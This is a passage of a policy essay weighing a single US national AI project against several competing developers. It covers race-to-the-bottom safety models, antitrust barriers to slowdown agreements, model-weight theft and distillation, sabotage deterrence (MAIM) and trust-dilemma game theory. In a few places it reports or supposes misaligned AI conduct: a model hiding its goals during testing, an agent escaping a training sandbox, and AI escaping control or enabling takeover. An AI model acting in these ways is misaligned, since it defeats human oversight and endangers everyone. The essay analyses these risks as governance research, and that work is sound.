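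The Manhattan Project also had a clearer goal. Its scientists needed one working weapon, and they knew they had succeeded when they exploded one in the desert in July 1945. Lawfare argues that leading in AI means leading in many different uses, and that the public, civilian Apollo programme is a better model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the related point that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the advantage from AI depends on how good it is. The director of an AI project could not say when it was finished, and might have to defend its lead indefinitely. A sudden intelligence explosion would weaken this objection, because the first country to have one might gain a nearly all-or-nothing advantage.

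In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. These analogies are now standard in government, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that the Manhattan Project framing, like other parts of the analogy, has received too little scrutiny, and concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

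According to Gibbons, the comparison helps in one respect, because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. The heads of AI companies decide whether to release models that other people might later use to harm millions. Aschenbrenner shares this worry and proposes the nuclear chain of command as the solution. But in the United States the president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with that.

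## Does having fewer projects reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety?

Supporters of a single project say one of its main safety benefits is that it would end competition between developers, so nobody could overtake it while it tested its models. But a merger can change both the number of remaining projects and how hostile they are, and a simple mathematical model shows why both matter.

### A model of the race

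*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

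The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 1, the most skilled team possible, taking every precaution, only ties with a team that has no skill and takes none. If μ is 10, a team gains very little by being careless.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without causing a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

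Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. This is less strange than it sounds, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the remaining problems are. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth e more than watching someone else win, provided the AI works, which happens with probability s. The team therefore gains ε × s × e/μ.
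- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n × e). If that is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The number of teams matters because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them.

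The formula needs at least two teams. A lone team wins whatever it does, so in the model it always chooses full safety.

### Fewer teams or friendlier ones

If μ is 1 and five developers compete with an enmity of 0.4, then n × e is 2, s is 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If the five merge into two national projects, each of which would consider the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe, e rises to 1. The product n × e is still 2, so the chance of disaster stays at 50%, because the extra hostility cancels the benefit of having fewer teams.

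Merging projects reduces the number of developers (n), while cooperation reduces the enmity between them (e). If the five developers became two and their enmity stayed at 0.4, n × e would be 0.8 and both would take every precaution. Five separate developers would also take every precaution if they halved their enmity to 0.2, making n × e equal to 1. A friendly merger might lower both numbers, and Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and sharing discoveries. But a merger meant to beat a foreign power could easily increase enmity.

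The two cases with a 50% risk also differ in how easily the developers could negotiate a way out. If all five developers agree to take every precaution, each can expect a payoff of 0.68, twice the 0.34 it gets from racing. A developer that secretly cheated while the others kept to the agreement would do best to lower its safety to 0.9, which would raise its payoff only to 0.69. Each of the two hostile projects can expect 0.5 from full safety and 0.25 from racing, but about 0.54 from the best way of cheating. The gain from cheating is therefore roughly four times as large for the two projects as for the five developers. A modest penalty might be enough to hold the five to an agreement, but the two would probably need serious inspections.

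### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If each team knows only its own skill, skilled teams take more precautions than unskilled ones. A team's safety level is then s = c/(n × e − e + 1), where c is its skill, n is the number of teams and e is how much each team minds a rival winning. If every team's skill is public, the leader only needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes more precautions when its lead is larger, and its safety level is the skill gap between the two teams divided by e.

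With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves, which aren't forecasts. The column for public skill probably fits the American developers best, since outsiders test each new model within days of its release. In that column, five fairly friendly teams are somewhat safer than two hostile ones. Making every team's skill public, rather than known only to that team, also makes the five safer but doesn't change the risk for the two.

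Supporters of Plan A want openness so that outsiders can check developers' safety claims, but openness also tells each team how close its rivals are, which can increase the pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. If openness reduces enmity enough, that benefit could outweigh the added pressure.

Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be unskilled than the best of two. Adding teams never helps when teams know everyone's skill, or when they know no one's, including their own.

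### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out regulators and safety work that also makes an AI more useful, and readers have suggested adding both. A regulator is easy to add to the model. If a law forced every team to keep s at 0.8 or higher, the risk in the five-team case would fall from 50% to 20%, and hostility would matter only if it made teams break the law. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in measuring s, which a regulator cannot observe directly.

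Safety work can also offset part of the competitive disadvantage it creates, because customers dislike software that lies to them or deletes their files. If precautions slowed a team only half as much as the model assumes, the equilibrium level of safety would double, and the five developers would take every precaution without merging or becoming any friendlier. Reducing the slowdown therefore raises safety in the model, as merging and cooperation do. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gains a team little.

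Other simplifications in the model are harder to fix. It assumes that all teams dislike each other equally, whereas an American developer may mind losing to a Chinese one more than to another American one. It also assumes that the race has a single finish and that teams cannot watch each other and respond along the way.

The model's most important assumption for a single project is that teams skimp on safety only to win. Real organisations also do it because they are over budget, overconfident or late. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight in January 1986, when managers launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned that cold weather might make its booster seals fail. A national AI project would have a budget to defend and a president expecting results, so it would still face some pressure, though presumably less than three companies selling rival products.

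### More projects, more attempts

In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer's misaligned AI could cause one, there is a separate argument for having fewer projects, because each additional project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous AI. That danger would remain even after one project built safe AI, if another could still build an unsafe one.

As with redundancy, how much this matters depends on whether safe AIs can contain a dangerous one. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI, independently of the others, and that nothing can stop a misaligned AI if it is the only advanced AI. With one project, the risk of disaster is 10%. With three, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned is 27%, so three projects are safer than one only if the aligned AIs would contain a misaligned one more than about 63% of the time. With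 five projects, the threshold is about 76%. Whether aligned AIs could succeed that often depends on the offence-defence balance.

The draws are not really independent, though. If all the developers make the same mistake, three projects are no more likely to produce a misaligned AI than one, but there is also no aligned AI to help. Similarity between projects therefore weakens both the urn argument and the case for redundancy.

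The risk also depends more on the number of models trained than on the number of organisations training them. A single project that trains a new model every two months trains as many in a year as three companies that each train one every six months. Merging the companies reduces the number of models only if the project's leaders choose to train less often. They would be freer to do so than any competing company is, but they would also have more chips to train with.

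The reply to the urn argument is that a single project has no backup. Its leaders would choose one approach to alignment, and if the AI behaved well in tests while pursuing other goals, the people best placed to notice would be the ones who had trained it and believed it was safe. With several projects, a developer whose method fails can copy one that works, and a rival's researchers have the skill to find a fault and a reason to publicise it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) counts the loss of such outsiders as a disadvantage of centralising. A single project could hire independent critics, but they would need access to its models, which its leaders could withdraw.

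Some designs try to combine the benefits of having several projects with those of having one. Members of a coalition could train separate models on their own computers at an agreed pace, so that nobody gains by rushing. Or one project could carry out only the first and most expensive stage of training and test the result for catastrophic risks, while many companies turned the model into products. That would reduce the number of base models, but a hidden fault in the shared model would end up in every product.

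A merger might also make AI safer because a single project could be less effective and so develop AI more slowly. Some people expect this because of what happened in nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s before funding concentrated on one type of reactor and progress slowed. Others reply that fusion was hard with the materials of the time, and that funding concentrated because of that difficulty. Alignment researchers would have more time if a single project were slow, but less if it pooled everyone's chips and sped up.

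### Competition over safety

Competition can also push developers to be more careful. According to Forethought, it can lead them to examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

Something like this happened in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A state monopoly seems unlikely to have made that commitment so quickly, because nobody would have embarrassed it into doing so.

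Competition can encourage developers to use outside evaluators, which are visible and fairly cheap. It is a poor way to get precautions that are expensive or that outsiders can't see, such as an extra month spent checking a model for hidden goals, because customers can't reward what they don't know about. Competition on safety probably works best once someone independent has made it easy to compare developers' safety, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators.

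A single project would not end competition entirely either, because its teams could race one another. Researchers would compete for chips, for promotion, and to have their designs chosen for the next large training run. A team leader who reported a worrying test result might lose chips to another team. In the model's terms, enmity should be lower inside one organisation than between companies, since everyone shares in the success. A director can also order all the teams to take more precautions, but only if the director wants to and hears about the worrying result.

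Forethought concludes that one Western project would reduce racing between Western developers, "but maybe not a lot", because well-regulated companies competing over safety would also race less. That estimate depends heavily on how good the regulation is. Effective American regulation was easier to imagine in late 2024, when Forethought published the note, than after the White House told the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

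### The pressure in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement has since reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories believe that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that society may need more time. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

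The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the statement comes from people who help set the pace. The belief is also convenient for them, because it lets them blame competitors for their own speed. They did not ask for a merger. They describe pressure on both companies and countries, and a national project would relieve only the pressure on companies. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, added in a comment that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

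On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. It proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to bring authoritarian ones into the arrangement (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He had already written in April that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with other developers before going further.

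When an AI agent got out of a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, in September, OpenAI alone stopped both training and testing its strongest models for a time. Anthropic later delayed its next model's training too. Developers can evidently slow down unilaterally even under close competition. But both delays were short, and OpenAI describes its own as coming "at a real competitive cost". Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman has told staff OpenAI may slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, and that he hopes rivals will follow. If they do not, a developer might well accept a few weeks' delay after a frightening incident but still refuse to stop for a year.

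Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November calls for agreed limits on superintelligence, arguing that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. They say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

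To compare models, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own scores. A single score that every developer can calculate would make an agreement much easier to write. But it could miss large gains in capability, because training that teaches a model to solve problems by trial and error can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting text. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

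The plan's success would depend on enforcement. A public score lets every developer see how close its competitors are, which makes a race more dangerous if nothing holds them to the agreement. With inspectors and penalties, the score would help catch developers who broke it.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to cooperate on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour would probably pass this test. An agreement to stop training more capable models is much harder to defend, because it slows product improvements that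 customers normally want.

A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected any defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers who say that racing is dangerous are making a similar argument. They could reply that they want to set a minimum safety standard and then compete above it, which is closer to what ordinary standards bodies do.

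On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

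Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew what they were doing. The suit may fail because publicly supporting a slowdown is not obviously the same as agreeing to one. Even so, a company's lawyers will notice that asking for a waiver can be cited in a complaint.

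Fear of antitrust law can prevent useful work even where the law would allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the view that antitrust concerns may rule out tests of unreleased ones. Testing by a rival is most useful before release, because the developer can still fix problems before anyone else uses the model.

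Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but still want safety talks and propose a way to structure them.

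The suspicion is reasonable, because three companies that agreed to train new models less often would save a lot of money and could keep charging for the old ones. An exemption limited to safety work that a regulator could observe would be harder to abuse than general permission to slow down.

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion on a planned agreement. One expert thought this process suited the problem well but wished for more confidence in the current agencies. Just Security points out that an answer often takes months, which is too slow when the danger is urgent. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a practising antitrust lawyer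 argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and research, but it is less reassuring for a joint pause, the agreement that would most relieve the pressure to race.

A clear statute would avoid most of this antitrust trouble. A company that delays a training run because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors, and the plaintiffs in the September case stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November could therefore allow several developers to slow down together without an antitrust exemption. If Congress passes neither such a law nor an exemption, the developers can each slow down alone, or sign an agreement and risk being sued.

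## How would rival states respond to a single national project?

An American law could slow or merge American developers, but it would not apply in China. If the United States founded a project to reach advanced AI first, China could speed up its own work, steal the American project's research, sabotage or openly attack the project, or negotiate. It could also do several of these at once, such as negotiating in public while its spies target the project's data centres.

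Rival states' response would depend on how much power they thought the winner would get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and rivals are racing too or soon will. If sole control would not give a decisive advantage, there would be no point at which a country had won the race. They point out that nobody talks about a race for GDP, and a country that falls behind in ordinary technology can catch up later. A government that expected AI to work like that might still steal American models to save money, but it would have little reason to risk a war over them.

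### Speeding up

The mildest response would be for rivals to race harder. Supporters of an American project tend to assume that China will pursue advanced AI just as hard whether or not the project exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that one state's decision to race affects the other's, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. If they were right, founding a project to win such a race could start one.

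Chinese developers are already close behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the smallest on record, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result. The gap in cyber capabilities looked much larger in July, when American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

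The gap is probably better measured in months than in percentages. Also in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Because the best closed models had improved so quickly that spring, a score of 32% against 76% can reflect a delay of about half a year. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap was about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a model Anthropic released in June.

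China's weakness is chips. After a summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department also tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad that week. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he may have exaggerated. But if he is roughly right, China could not speed up much, however frightened it was. That would help the US keep its lead but make the situation less stable, because a government that can't keep up by building has more reason to steal or sabotage.

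### Stealing the weights

A rival that could not build an equally good model might copy the project's weights instead. In a 2024 study, researchers at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws.

One defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the building. If the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and the outgoing connection carries only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief inside the network would need 200 days to send out a full copy, and the guards would have a fair chance of noticing. A company that serves millions of customers can't limit its traffic so tightly, and it keeps copies of its models in many data centres. A secret project with a few hundred users could protect its weights much better, although a private company could protect an unreleased model in the same way.

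Stolen model weights soon go out of date, but they would be far more useful to a rival state if the model could do AI research, because the rival would then have AI researchers as good as the project's. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies of the model the rival could run.

Much of the recent public evidence concerns a cheaper method called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". According to Egypt Independent's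 *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026), the firms allegedly wanted to save money and get to market faster, which companies would want whether or not their government was racing for superintelligence.

Foreign developers can distill a model by using the product, without breaking into the developer's systems. A national project that kept its best model secret would prevent that model from being distilled, but would lose the revenue and public benefit of releasing it. If the project let companies sell its models, foreign developers could keep distilling them.

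### One target or several

Supporters of a merger say it would leave fewer targets and bring more help from the state. How much this improves security depends on which risks are compared. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20% chance per year of losing their best model weights. The chance that at least one company loses them is 49%, so a merged project would be safer if it kept its annual risk below 49%, which seems easy to do.

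But the government could guard three companies too. If its help cut each company's risk of theft to 8%, the chance of at least one theft would be 22%, and the merged project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. It might not be, because a foreign intelligence service could concentrate its best people on one organisation. The service would also start early, since founding the project would show that Washington thought the technology decisive, and some of the first job applicants might well be spies.

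These numbers are invented, and they don't reflect that some thefts are worse than others. Weights stolen from the third-best company would be less useful to a rival than weights stolen from a project that has every company's methods, which is a reason to keep the companies separate. The best reason to merge them is that the government may not have enough skilled people to guard several sites. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

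In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that securing an American superintelligence project against spies also gives rivals who fear losing a stronger reason to use force. If spies can get in, they add, rivals will keep pace with the project and the United States will gain little from it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope that the threat of force would deter anyone from starting such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

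Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's bid for dominance through AI threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state succeeds, it can dominate the others, and if it loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade a training run, attack the data centre's computers, or bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough, compared with building superintelligence, that no state could expect to complete an open bid for dominance, and that the AI powers are already in this position.

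They admit that keeping the arrangement stable could require governments to tell one another which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. States would continue to compete in ordinary AI, and would cooperate to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

If this is right, a project that seeks strategic advantage would undermine its own goal. Saboteurs could also easily remove its lead, because when the gap is 4 to 7 months, damage that takes half a year to repair would bring the two sides roughly level.

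Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A training run for superintelligence uses the same chips and buildings as a training run for the next commercial model, so a government might bomb an ordinary business by mistake or wait too long. If AI improves gradually, no particular moment justifies an attack. If it improves very fast, the decisive period could end before anyone has interpreted the satellite images.

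The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests, because a state has to strike first, in peacetime, to enforce the arrangement. Forethought raised the same objection to Plan A's threats to data centres. Sabotage may also only delay the targeted project, since its developers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and replace the chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that deterrence doesn't need certainty, and that a president might hesitate to spend a trillion dollars on something a rival would probably wreck. That seems fair for a project concentrated on a few large sites. But the president could also bury and scatter the data centres, which would make the project harder to hit and observe. MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why a frightened government would want to sabotage a rival's project than as a plan for keeping the peace.

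### Open attack

An open attack on a nuclear power would make sense only if the alternative looked nearly as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could, for example, cripple an enemy's infrastructure, but the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would prevent that retaliation. AI might help create such a monopoly by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by developing effective missile defences.

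Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage must expect something like the strategic monopoly, because a weaker advantage would leave nuclear deterrence in place. A rival that believed the same would have to act before the project finished. It might launch a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to remove the American lead without starting an all-out war. If Chinese leaders thought American domination was as bad as an all-out war, and were sure a limited strike would stop the project, they would do better to strike whenever they thought the project was more likely to succeed than the strike was to escalate. American officials who boasted about the project's progress would therefore strengthen the case for an attack.

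There is little evidence about whether states behave this way. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players don't suffer the losses of a war, so they are probably more willing to fight than governments are.

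According to Katzke and Futerman, a racing state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and it would have no need to race either.
- It might hide how far it had got, which would be hard when the work needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. The race would then be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

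### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of racing often accept that everyone would be better off if nobody raced, but say that holding back is too dangerous for any state. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this argument, represent it with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the state's own payoff, the second is its rival's, and higher is better.

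| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is better for the state whatever its rival does. The state gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think this picture overrates the prize. They grant the beliefs that motivate the race, that superintelligence would overpower even a nuclear state and that governments know it, and then ask what else would follow. Rivals would have grounds for war. An AI able to defeat any army would also be able to defeat its owner's if it escaped control, and AI that improves fast enough to give a decisive advantage leaves the least time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it would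 have as large an advantage over their own courts and legislature as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Racing alone is therefore worth much less than restraint on both sides:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this trust dilemma, the state does best by doing what its rival does. It should race if the rival races, because 1 is better than 0, and hold back if the rival holds back, because 10 is better than 2. Either outcome is stable once both sides expect it, so what each state does depends on how much it trusts the other.

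### How much trust is enough?

The required level of trust can be calculated. In a less extreme example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 6, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back.

- Holding back is worth 10p on average, since the state gets 10 if the rival also holds back and nothing if it races.
- Racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2.

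If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state does better by holding back when 10p > 4p + 2, or p > 1/3. This can be true even if the state thinks its rival will probably race.

The threshold depends on two differences. One is how much worse it is to race alone than to share in mutual restraint, here 10 − 6 = 4. The other is how much worse it is to be caught holding back than to race along with the rival, here 2 − 0 = 2. Dividing the second by the sum of both gives 2/6. Other payoffs give very different answers:

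| Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Restraint alone | Trust needed before holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | −10 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The top row uses Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs. They conclude that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement, which is true at 11% but doubtful at 75%. The −10 represents the view, common among governments facing an enemy, that being caught unprepared would be a catastrophe far worse than an ordinary race.

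### Objections to the trust dilemma

The payoffs are assigned to the state, but its leaders decide whether to race, and they may rank the outcomes differently from their citizens. Katzke and Futerman count the end of democracy as a loss, but a president who expected to control the AI afterwards might not. If such leaders valued racing alone at 11 and the other payoffs stayed at 10, 2 and 0, no amount of trust would be enough to make them cooperate. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma even though their citizens were in a trust dilemma. This is probably the most serious objection, because the concentration of power that makes the race dangerous also makes winning it attractive to whoever would hold that power. Companies can have a similar effect if the profits from racing persuade governments to let them continue.

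Another objection concerns how likely the AI is to escape control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on this, but leaders will. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building it below 10%, and officials who thought alignment was easy would require an even lower chance.

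Inspections are the other weak point. Arms control is rare partly because inspectors who can see enough to verify an agreement may also see military secrets. It works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian goods and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition but think superintelligence would meet both, since nobody uses it yet and building it takes enormous data centres. Critics reply that there is no clear boundary, because developers get closer to superintelligence by training better versions of models they already sell. A government could also hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses that much power. Limiting all very large training runs would remove the need to determine which ones aimed at superintelligence, but it would also restrict a lot of profitable business.

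None of this makes the prisoner's dilemma the right model. Anyone who uses it has to believe that a state does better by racing while its rival holds back than by mutual restraint, even after allowing for war, loss of control and the abuse of power. Supporters of a national project seldom defend that belief directly. They usually argue that China can't be trusted, which is a claim about p and is consistent with the trust dilemma.

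### Would the leader stop?

One reply to fears about loss of control is that a larger lead gives a project time to pause. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for a year when test results looked worrying and still finish first. Aschenbrenner and MacAskill both want a lead partly for this reason. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, because in the model a leader who knows its rivals' skill takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

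America's lead over China is currently too small for a long pause. Pooling American chips might add some months to it, but China might then respond by speeding up or stealing the model. The United States also would not know exactly how large its lead was. If American intelligence estimated it at six months but could be wrong by four months in either direction, a president determined not to lose could safely pause for only two. That might be enough time to test a promising alignment method, but it would not be enough to invent a fundamentally new one.

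Others doubt that a project founded to win would use its lead to stop. Its budget would depend on the claim that China was close behind, so any proposal to pause would sound like accepting defeat. Test results are often ambiguous, and the people interpreting them would have joined the project because they believed in winning. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Allied investigators concluded in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, even though fear of a German bomb had been the original reason for hurrying. The precedent is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan.

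A government could reduce this danger by deciding beforehand which test results would force a pause, and by giving someone outside the project the power to impose it. The kill switches MacAskill proposes for the founding countries would do some of this. A purely American project would have no equivalent unless Congress created one, and Congress would be under the same pressure to win.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are even more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) they consider four paths: a US national project, light regulation much like today's, mutual threats of sabotage, and an international "off switch" followed by a halt. In the first, the United States races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. They think every path except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe,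 through loss of control, misuse, war or a lasting authoritarian regime.

A national project would have to avoid all four of these to succeed. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each one, independently, it would have only a 41% chance of avoiding them all. The 80% is made up, but the example shows how a plan can fail even when each part looks fairly safe. The halt that Barnett and Scher prefer is also demanding, because China and the United States would both have to agree to it and keep to it.

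### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

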